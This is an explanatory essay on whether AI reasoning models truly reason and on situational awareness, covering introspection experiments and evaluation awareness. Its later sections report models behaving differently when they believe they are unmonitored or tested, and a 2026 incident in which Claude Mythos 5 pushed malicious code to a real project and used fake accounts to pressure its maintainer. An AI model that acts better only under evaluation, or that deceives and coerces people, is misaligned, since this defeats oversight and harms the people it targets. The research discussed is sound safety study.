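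Kambhampati accepts that the models work, and he told Quanta that "we are in wondrous times". He hypothesizes that they do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. A model absorbs a huge number of worked examples in training. The words in its chain of thought don't have to describe anything, as long as they make a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

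This explains the tampering experiments well, since irrelevant text may also trigger recall. It also explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. Developers can generate many attempts, keep the ones that work, and train on those.

An open problem has no known proof to retrieve, even approximately, so the models must be retrieving pieces of proofs. Kambhampati describes them as "stitching together" a plausible result, which someone can then verify. Human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known pieces, so reusing pieces doesn't distinguish retrieval from reasoning. The difference has to lie in how the system chooses which pieces to join.

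If a model picks lemmas because they often appear near similar words, many of its proof steps will be faulty, since a lemma that resembles the right one may need an assumption that doesn't hold. Something has to catch these errors. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, Lean does this, so one could say that the model retrieves lemmas and Lean checks them. If Bubeck is right that the unit distance proof used no outside checker, then the model either caught its own errors or chose lemmas by whether their conditions were met. Both count as reasoning on most functional definitions, and the second looks very like the general procedure in Nicholas Shea's account, which works the same way whatever the subject.

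So approximate retrieval can explain the mathematics only if "retrieval" includes checking whether the pieces fit, and in that sense it no longer contrasts with reasoning. A narrower version of the claim would still be informative, namely that among equally difficult problems, success depends on how common similar examples were in training.

The evidence on this narrower version is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing, which fits the hypothesis if, as Shojaee and colleagues suspect, the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with 100 pairs in a four-seat boat than with five pairs in a three-seat boat, and worked solutions for 100 pairs are very unlikely to be more common than those for five. Difficulty explains that result better than familiarity does. A defender of the hypothesis could say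 that the model retrieved the trick for one pair and repeated it 99 times, but a sensible person would also solve the puzzle by finding a trick and repeating it correctly.

Kambhampati does not consider his case closed, according to Quanta Magazine. A decisive test would need control over the training data. Researchers could train two models on the same mathematics, except with every use of a certain technique removed from one training set, and see whether the model trained on that set could still find proofs that need the technique.

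### Right for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, wants models to get "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". Her group found that reasoning models could do very well on carefully designed, analogy-like visual puzzles through surface-level shortcuts. Those models solved the puzzles by an output definition, but by a capacity definition they may not have learned what the puzzles were meant to test.

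Mitchell's concern with trust suggests reading "right for the wrong reasons" as a practical claim rather than a remark about a model's inner life. On this reading, a system is right for the wrong reasons if whatever produced its correct answers will produce wrong ones in new cases that the proper method would handle.

Suppose the rule in a set of puzzles is to pick the closed shape, but the closed shape is also always the largest. A high score can't show whether a model is choosing by closure or by size. New puzzles where the closed shape is small can test this. If the model's accuracy drops sharply, it was relying on size. If its accuracy stays the same, it wasn't relying on size, though it might be using another shortcut. Millière and Buckner describe an older example, in which models that could solve advanced maths problems sometimes failed variations on the question of whether a kilogram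 of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, apparently because the familiar wording triggered a familiar answer.

The new cases have to be about as hard as the old ones. Apple's larger puzzles aren't, because a longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if its method is sound. A fairer test keeps the puzzle the same size and starts it from an unexpected position, where reciting the standard sequence of moves won't help. Pushkin and Abbé came close to this test when they showed o4-mini a single position from the middle of a Tower of Hanoi solution, together with the strategy, and asked for the next move. With up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% at any step. A model that could only recite the solution from the beginning would have done much worse.

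Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes it as a measure of whether models answer simple questions consistently. The exam tests this in two different ways, by repeating a question and by changing it slightly.

Suppose two models each score 95% on a test of 100 questions. The first has a 5% chance of error on any question, so it will get a given question right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. The second always answers the same 95 questions correctly and always misses the other five. Taking a majority vote over many attempts will remove nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the second's. Pushkin and Abbé saw the second pattern in Checker Jumping, where voting failed because the model kept making the same mistake on the same few steps. Random errors are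 compatible with having the right method, but if a model reaches its correct answers for the wrong reason, we should expect its errors to depend on irrelevant features of the question, such as its wording.

Knowing how a system works can sometimes replace part of this testing. Marcus describes an experiment at Tufts University that compared robot-control models with a hybrid that had an explicit planner. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. On a four-block version that was new to all of them, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others failed completely. These robot models aren't reasoning models in the sense used here, but the case shows why engineers care about process. If a planner applies the same rule to any number of blocks, they have some reason to expect it to succeed with one more.

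Unfamiliar kinds of problems are a harsher test than variations on familiar ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in novel environments that take many steps to complete. Both models are now out of date, so their scores are little evidence of what the best systems can do today. But the scores show that a model can be strong in mathematics and programming and still fail almost completely at something new.

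How a model reaches an answer matters less when someone can check the answer. Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures through statistical associations that nobody fully understands. A proof that Lean has checked is correct however the model found it. A diagnosis usually comes with no such check. Before relying on a model's diagnoses, a hospital would want to see that they stayed the same if the patient's name or the order of the symptoms changed, and that they changed if a blood test result was different.

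## What does situational awareness have to include?

When a hospital changes a patient's name to see whether an AI model's diagnosis changes, it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real cases. A model that could tell them apart might answer less carefully in real cases. This possibility is a large part of why AI researchers study situational awareness, a term that comes from earlier research on pilots and other people who run complicated machines.

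### Situation awareness in people

Endsley's *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* defines situation awareness as "the perception of the elements in the environment", the comprehension of their meaning, and the projection of their status in the near future. A driver at a junction perceives a van, comprehends that it isn't slowing for the red light, and projects that it will cross her path. A learner might see the same van and not realise what it is about to do.

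Endsley distinguishes awareness from the decision that follows it. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an airliner because its crew mistook the plane for a hostile aircraft. Endsley thinks the crew went wrong in identifying the plane, not in their rule for dealing with hostile aircraft.

The Vincennes case is a fair answer to a sceptic's objection, which Pew reports in the same volume, that situation awareness is like the emperor's new clothes because researchers really want good performance. Better information about the plane would have saved it, but more practice at firing missiles would not. A driver can also know exactly what is happening at a junction and still brake too late, so good awareness does not guarantee good performance.

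In Endsley's account, operators mostly keep track of their surroundings, and researchers could assume that a pilot knew she was the one flying the plane.

### How AI researchers changed the definition

AI researchers made knowledge of oneself central to situational awareness. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, uses the term for "a cluster of skills" that includes making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world and understanding one's position relative to others who may have power over oneself. Cotra describes a spectrum from video-game characters that show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game, through mice and dogs, to schoolchildren who can guess what their teachers want.

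GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, is hard to place on this spectrum. Cotra notes that it had some knowledge of language models and of OpenAI, but couldn't consistently predict text about its own architecture. A dog knows far fewer facts than GPT-3, and nothing about how breeders produced it, but it makes better use of what it knows. For example, it may learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking.

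*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines situational awareness as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its context, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. The paper is mainly concerned with systems that do this reliably without being prompted to think about themselves.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define situational awareness by what a model knows instead. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and has this knowledge in "self-locating" form. They illustrate self-locating knowledge with a story about Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious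 illness, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

The self-locating clause is an important addition, but the first clause is too demanding. Berglund and colleagues require the model to understand its development as well as a human engineer would. This fails the parity test, because a student can know that she is sitting an exam without knowing how brains develop or how examiners set the pass mark.

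Rudolf Laine and colleagues (2024) dropped the requirement for an engineer's knowledge and made action an explicit part of the definition. As *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) summarises their definition, a situationally aware model has knowledge of itself, makes inferences about its situation and acts on both. For example, it might know that it is a language model and infer from a prompt that it is probably being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example that requires action, in which someone tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. The model isn't told which it is, so it has to know that it is an AI and use that fact to choose the language.

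The third part has to mean an ability to act, because a model may recognise a test and have no reason to behave differently, just as an honest student behaves the same way whether or not the teacher is watching. The German instruction avoids this problem by giving the model a reason to show what it knows.

Some AI researchers still use Endsley's sense of situational awareness. SA-Bench, a benchmark for language models, tests perception, comprehension and projection, while Laine's benchmark has over 13,000 questions in seven categories about the model and its circumstances. A high score on one is therefore little evidence of how a model would do on the other. *AI Awareness* (2025) notes that the classical accounts describe a loop inside a person's head, while current studies of language models measure its observable outcomes. In the terms used for understanding, researchers have moved from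 a causal-role definition towards a capacity definition.

### Why "awareness" sounds like consciousness

None of these AI definitions requires consciousness. Ngo and colleagues say that researchers can test situational awareness by behaviour and that it "should not be confused with notions of awareness in philosophy or psychology".

The word "aware" can suggest conscious experience, as when we say that a patient under anaesthetic is unaware of the surgeon. But it can also be used without implying experience, as when a journalist reports that a ministry was aware of a leak. Researchers who studied pilots had little need to separate the two uses, since the pilots were conscious. *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness* (Smith and Hancock, 1995) even defines situation awareness as a form of consciousness. For machines, *Just aware enough* (2026) recommends the word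 "awareness" because awareness comes in degrees, which lets researchers compare systems without first settling whether any are conscious.

### Self-knowledge, introspection and self-location

In 2022 Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *Taken out of context*, separated three abilities that people often treat as one. Self-knowledge is knowing facts about oneself, such as what kind of network one is and who built it. Introspection is getting some of those facts directly, instead of inferring them from training data or one's own behaviour. Self-location is what the amnesiac lacks. A model that self-locates does something when it learns that a model of its name should do it, but treats the same information about another model as just a fact.

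Using the word "I" correctly isn't enough for self-location. A network could treat "I" and its own name as interchangeable in every sentence and still never act on what it reads about the model with that name.

Kokotajlo imagined three systems that each have two of the abilities and little or none of the third. One of them, OracleBot, predicts text, and its training data includes many interpretability studies of language models. It knows a lot about OracleBot, and it has developed internal connections that let it predict what such a study would find in OracleBot better than it can for any other model. But it does not know that it is OracleBot, so nothing it learns about OracleBot changes what it does.

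HelperBot books flights and edits documents. It knows what HelperBot is and which behaviour earns it reward, and it behaves accordingly. Its tasks are short and simple, so it never developed any direct access to its own workings.

GamerFriend plays video games and chats with the other players. It can sense its own goals and distinguish what it believes from what it has to say to please people. When a player mentions that the company now rewards longer conversations, GamerFriend immediately becomes chattier. But its makers removed everything about neural networks from its training data, and it hardly knows what a computer is.

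| Behaviour | Self-knowledge | Introspection | Self-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the model of its name was trained | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Predict its own inner states better than a well-informed outsider could | Some needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Become chattier on hearing that its reward has changed | One fact is enough | Not needed | Needed |
| Behave better in tests than in real use | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

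The last row matters most for safety. If HelperBot read that its developers test it with bookings for airports that don't exist, it could be careful only with those bookings. It would need to know that fact, recognise a made-up airport, and connect the name "HelperBot" to its own behaviour, but it wouldn't need to introspect.

A system can discover which system it is without looking inward. A chatbot can find out from a line in its instructions that gives its name, just as the amnesiac could from a passport.

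Berglund and colleagues ran a simple test of whether models act on facts they learned in training. They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin", which answers in German and is made by a company called Latent AI. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the models could not write out any reasoning steps. Training repeatedly on the same descriptions left accuracy near zero. When the team rewrote each description in 300 ways, the models began to succeed, and larger models did better. The models did well when the prompt named the chatbot, but only partly succeeded when they had to work out its name from the company's.

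This shows that a model can act on a fact it has read without seeing an example of the behaviour. It doesn't show self-location, since the prompt specified whose behaviour to produce, and a model can imitate a character without identifying itself as that character.

### Do the five levels form one scale?

A recent scheme puts all these abilities on a single ladder. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, define five levels of situational awareness:

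1. Self-recognition: the system can identify itself as an AI.
2. Context recognition: it can tell different settings apart, such as testing and real use.
3. Training awareness: it understands how its developers trained it and what they rewarded.
4. Strategic awareness: it reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future.
5. Self-modelling: it predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its reasoning.

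If the levels form a single scale, each should depend on the ones below it. Kokotajlo's GamerFriend doesn't fit this order, because it has some access to its own workings (part of level 5) but knows nothing about how neural networks learn (level 3). A model could also have level 3 without level 2 if it understood its training in detail but couldn't tell a test from real use because the two looked identical.

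Sahoo and colleagues also change the meaning of the ladder's top level. They first define level 5 as self-modelling, but later describe it as the point at which a system can produce well-behaved outputs while keeping different objectives. Endsley's separation of awareness from decisions applies here, because two systems could have the same picture of themselves and their testers while only one had an objective that deception would serve. The step up to level 4 has a similar problem, since it relies on the premise that staying in use is valuable. That premise comes from a system's goals, and a system with a perfect picture of its situation might not share it.

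Sahoo and colleagues' main claim is that better logical reasoning pushes a system up the ladder. They write the rise in situational awareness as

$$\Delta SA \propto (1+\delta_D)(1+\delta_I)(1+\delta_A) - 1,$$

where the three $\delta$s are improvements in deduction, induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (guessing the best explanation). They conclude that balanced improvements are disproportionately dangerous. Improving all three by 10% gives 0.331, while improving one of them by 30% gives 0.3, so for small gains the difference is slight. For large gains it is considerable, since doubling all three gives 7, and putting the whole improvement into one gives 3. But the formula isn't based on any measurements, and it treats situational awareness as a single quantity, which the five levels don't establish.

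They support the claim by arguing that logic works the same way whatever the subject, so a system that reasons better about chemistry should reason better about itself. The rules are the same for every subject, but people and models both apply them less well to some subjects than to others, as the experiments on believable and unbelievable syllogisms found. One of their own examples shows how easily the rules can be misapplied: systems trained on human feedback match people's preferences, "I" match people's preferences, so "I" was probably trained on human feedback. They label this a deduction, but it is only a reasonable guess at an explanation, because it has the same invalid form as "All birds have feathers; penguins have feathers; so penguins are birds".

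The example also starts with a first-person premise. OracleBot could reason flawlessly from a thousand facts about OracleBot and never conclude what it should do itself, because no rule of logic supplies the premise "I am OracleBot". Sahoo and colleagues assume that models already have such premises, which is reasonable for chatbots trained to say what they are. Better reasoning should then help a model draw more conclusions from its self-location, but it won't give self-location to a model that lacks it.

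*Just aware enough* proposes describing systems by profiles with several dimensions. That suits these cases better than a single level, because GamerFriend and OracleBot would get different profiles and neither would have to rank above the other.

### Is introspection an extra condition?

Some critics want proof of introspection before crediting a model with situational awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says the studies with positive results confuse pattern recognition with "genuine introspective access". A model that recognises a public benchmark, for instance, may just have memorised it.

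A student who recognises last year's exam paper has also relied on memory, yet she knows exactly what is in front of her. Her memory won't help her recognise a new paper. That limit is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar evaluations, but it is unrelated to introspection. The critics have a stronger case when a model describes its own tendencies, because it may have learned a stock description that happens to fit.

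Whether models introspect depends on how we define introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the common human example of hunger, where you can know that you are hungry without watching yourself look for food. Three proposals from 2025 differ on how much of this human ability a model must have to count as introspecting.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a lenient definition of introspection. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They exclude a case where Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times. The model couldn't read aloud and had most likely imitated what human writers say.

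Their positive example concerns temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. If the network gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the program picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With two tokens that score 2 and 0, the first gets 98% of the probability at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan asked an early Gemini model whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it correctly answered that it was low, pointing out that its replies had been consistent and unsurprising. At 1.5 the same question got a rambling and inaccurate reply. These are illustrations, with no measured success rate.

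The network computes its scores before the temperature is applied, so it can detect the temperature only from the text already in its context. Comșa and Shanahan accept this, and their definition allows a state to affect the model's report through the model's own output.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection more strictly. They require a process that gives the model information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They object that a person could pass the lenient test by waking up, reading a thermometer that someone else had used to take their temperature, and correctly reporting a fever, which isn't introspection.

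Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, plain or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then to say whether their temperature was high or low. They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures, which gave 567 answers per model. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the team compared a model's judgment of its own temperature with other models' judgments from the same prompt and sentence. The model was no more accurate than the other models, and neither was better than guessing.

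This is good evidence that the models lacked special access to their temperature. It is less useful for choosing between the definitions, because the lenient definition also requires accuracy, so reports no better than guesses fail both. A model would meet only the lenient definition if it judged its temperature well but an outsider judged it equally well.

The strict definition also has the awkward consequence that a model could stop counting as introspective without changing internally. This would happen if engineers invented a probe that needed little compute and read the relevant internal state as reliably as the model did. Song and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't match every intuition about extreme cases. They chose it for the practical purpose of identifying self-reports that provide information an external evaluator couldn't.

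Kokotajlo had suggested a similar comparison in 2022, with invented numbers. In his example, BigBot predicts which questions it will get right with 95% accuracy, but is only 90% accurate when predicting this for OmegaStar, a similar model. If OmegaStar is 90% accurate for both models, BigBot probably has some inside information about itself. A real experiment published the day after he wrote this found a similar pattern: one of two models with the same architecture seemed to introspect and the other didn't. He found that so implausible that he began to doubt the method. More encouragingly, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a later experiment in which Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

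*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests introspection by directly changing a model's internal state. A researcher finds the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. The conversation up to that point is the same with or without the injection, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

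A model under such an influence may just output the word, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the Golden Gate Bridge, which is different from noticing the pattern. Control trials help to rule this out. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with a prompt stating that half the trials have no injection. A model that always said yes would be right on about half the trials. If it guessed from 50 possible words, it would also name the right one in only about one of every 50 injections. To pass, a model has to say yes more often when there is an injection than when there isn't, and then name the concept.

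Lindsey found that Claude models sometimes managed this, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of those tested. He concludes that the models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but that it is highly unreliable and still usually fails. The result is stronger evidence than the temperature experiments that models can access their own internal states, though an artificial injection may be easier or harder to notice than a model's ordinary states.

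Even if all these experiments had failed, the models could still have been situationally aware. People learn most facts about their own situation from outside sources. An employee knows she is on probation because she read it in her contract, and a patient learns his blood pressure from a cuff. Requiring introspection for such facts would fail the parity test. It would also do little to help predict whether a model will behave differently when it recognises a test, since HelperBot could behave differently without introspection.

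Other purposes require introspection. For example, a hospital might want to ask a model how sure it is of a diagnosis. If the model's answer draws only on the text it has just written, a second model could read the same text and judge the reliability of the diagnosis equally well. Asking the first model would help only if that model had the kind of access that Song and colleagues require.

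## Are current AI systems situationally aware?

In October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues judged it "weakly implausible" that AI models have situational awareness. Their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, uses Rudolf Laine's definition, which has three parts: self-knowledge, inference and action. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that newer Claude models were much more likely than an older one to suspect that AISI was testing their conduct. The two reports seem to conflict, because a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is one part of situational awareness.

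### How the review reached its verdict

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception, self-preservation and situational awareness. Three of the researchers separately scored each study, for each property it examined, on construct validity (whether it measured the right thing), content validity (whether it covered the whole property) and external validity (whether its results would carry over to real use). They scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and used the majority score.

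A fixed rule converted each study's scores into a judgment. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as "speculative". Otherwise, its finding counted as highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on whether it favored the property, if the study had two or more "reasonable" scores, and as weakly plausible or weakly implausible if it had fewer. These labels grade the evidence and aren't probabilities. "Weakly implausible" means that the evidence was, on balance, against the property but had notable flaws.

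Six of the studies concerned situational awareness. In the best known, Laine and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on their benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its tasks include judging whether a piece of text comes from a test or from real use. Every model beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below a human baseline on some tasks. Uuk and colleagues count this study as evidence against situational awareness, and note that the scores correlated moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. That correlation casts doubt on what the dataset measures, but it isn't evidence that the models lacked situational awareness. Laine's team also found that chat models beat their own base models on the dataset but not on general knowledge, so the dataset seems to measure something besides general knowledge. That might just be what developers taught chat models to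 say about themselves.

The review also cites Binder and colleagues' introspection experiment as evidence against situational awareness, because the ability they found didn't generalise reliably. But situational awareness doesn't require introspection, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The strongest negative evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) gave the leading models of 2025 eleven tests of whether they could use reasoning about themselves, their environment and their deployment to achieve a goal. No model reached a level that worried the researchers. They designed the tests to support the argument that a model that fails them almost certainly can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The tests therefore check for a dangerous level of situational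 awareness, and a model could fall well short of that level and still recognise an ordinary test as a test.

On the other side, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{test}) > s(\text{real})\big),$$

the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92. All three raters marked this study's construct validity "insufficient". Many of the tests were public, so the models might have remembered them from training.

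If a model remembered a share $m$ of the tests and guessed blindly about everything else, its AUC would be $(1+m)/2$, so memory alone could produce a score of 0.83 only if the model remembered about two thirds of the tests. That is possible, but people scored 0.92, presumably without having memorised the datasets, so the transcripts must have contained other clues. A more serious problem is that these people weren't taking any of the tests, so a model could also spot a test in someone else's transcript without applying anything to itself.

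The two remaining studies do concern the model's own situation. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues gave Claude models information about how training might change their values. The models sometimes behaved differently when they believed nobody was monitoring them. They used facts about their situation, but the researchers had supplied most of those facts. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. This result is harder to explain as a stock self-description, because one learned in earlier training wouldn't easily have changed to fit the new behaviour.

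| Study | Direction | Construct | Content | External | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laine and colleagues | Against | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Binder and colleagues | Against | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Phuong and colleagues | Against | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Needham and colleagues | For | Insufficient | Caution | Caution | Speculative |
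| Greenblatt and colleagues | For | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| Betley and colleagues | For | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |

### How firm is the verdict?

Construct validity and content validity in the DeepMind study were each rated "reasonable" by only two of the three raters. If one of those ratings had been "caution" instead, the study would have dropped to "weakly implausible" and the review would have had no strong evidence in either direction.

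Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more lenient raters would have concluded. The overall verdict becomes "highly implausible" under strict scoring and "weakly plausible" under lenient scoring. No other property in the review changes direction like this. Strict scoring probably gives a more confident verdict because strict raters fail any study that didn't rule out memorisation, which removes the positive studies and leaves no positive evidence to weigh against the DeepMind result. Because the verdict changes direction with the scoring, it is better described as unsettled than as evidence that models lack situational awareness.

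The review's evidence was also already old when it was published. Its authors stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and assessed models released up to the middle of that year. They acknowledge that newer models have surpassed these.

### What developers and evaluators have reported since

With each major model, developers publish a system card that describes how they tested it. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was an early sign that evaluation awareness was becoming a practical problem. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out its testers or refused to go along with them about 13% of the time, far more than earlier models. When it did, it generally behaved unusually well. When an automated tester tried to make it agree blindly with some political views, it replied, "I think you're testing me".

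Anthropic's researchers also suppressed patterns of internal activity that responded to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases behaved worse, which is evidence that recognising a test affected its behaviour. Even with these patterns suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test mainly reminds the model of its ethical principles, which would be less worrying than a plan to deceive.

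Most of the 2026 reports found signs that models recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it declined to formally assess the model's alignment. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than previous models. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced it more than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict what they will do in real use.

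Nearly all of these figures come from tests, and a model that called everything a test would identify every one correctly. Suspicion of being tested counts as awareness only if it is rarer when the situation is real. The little evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in only 0.76% of its internal real-world traffic. But the open model Qwen3.5-27B said it suspected an evaluation in 9.5% of a set of real users' conversations, not far below its 14.0% on a standard set of harmful requests. Some of those suspicions may have been correct, since some of the users may have been testing the chatbot.

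### Awareness that models do not put into words

The rate at which a model mentions being tested is only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, so a fall in that rate doesn't show that the model recognises fewer tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from AISI's testing. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. Yet when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

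Asking a model whether it recognized its situation may prompt recognition that was absent at the time. To avoid this, researchers look for signs of recognition in the network's internal activity.

Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that card, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A breakdown by turn, meaning each of the model's contributions to a conversation, is more revealing:

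| What the researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Spoken awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model mentioned a test in fewer than one in twenty of those. The model openly said that it suspected a test in 1.1% of turns, and the internal method found no clear signs in about three quarters of those (0.8% of all turns). The method may therefore also miss many cases where the model doesn't mention a test. It may raise false alarms too, and their number can't be estimated from the breakdown.

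Work on open models supports this caution. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They built a simple detector from the difference between a model's internal activity on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer in each model, the detector distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. The models' written answers rarely showed this awareness. Even in the model that showed it most often, only 6.1% of answers contained any sign of it, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous.

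If the detector measured the same awareness that the models occasionally expressed in their outputs, its scores should have been higher on the prompts where they expressed it. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than that of a detector using a random direction. The detector may instead have picked up some of the differences in topic and style between test questions and ordinary conversations. Still, pushing a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side made it mention tests more often, so the pattern has some connection to the model's output.

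Donnelly and colleagues tested how far such methods can be trusted. They built a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a particular symbol to its answer when it treats a prompt as a test, but seldom mentions tests in its reasoning. The symbol gave them an approximate way to check each method's results. They tried ten simple detectors, 22 versions of a method that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. None reliably found the cases that the symbol marked.

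Their model mostly reacted to exam-like prompts. With no special instructions, it marked 90.8% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice benchmark and none of the harmful requests. Recognising an exam question is an easy kind of evaluation awareness, and the methods couldn't detect even that. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but Opus 4.6 identified so many tests when asked that there is still good evidence that some models recognise tests without saying so.

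### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The model correctly identified that it was in an exercise but wrongly treated a real person as part of it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had even reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably real.

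In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked the model whether the maintainer was real and studied its arguments. In 90% of its answers, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was staged, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it argued that its surroundings must be artificial because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. In 2%, it cited material that it had posted itself. The last two errors are failures to know the date and to recognise its own work, which are among the most basic parts of situational awareness. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning because all three arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on with its task.

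They then replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Even with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Since Laine's definition requires only an ability to act on such knowledge, the model may have been situationally aware in those runs without acting on what it knew. Or it may have reached the correct answer only because it was asked, and never considered the matter during the attack.

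AISI also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the newer Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked. The newer Claude models suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models are better behaved or better at noticing when someone is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

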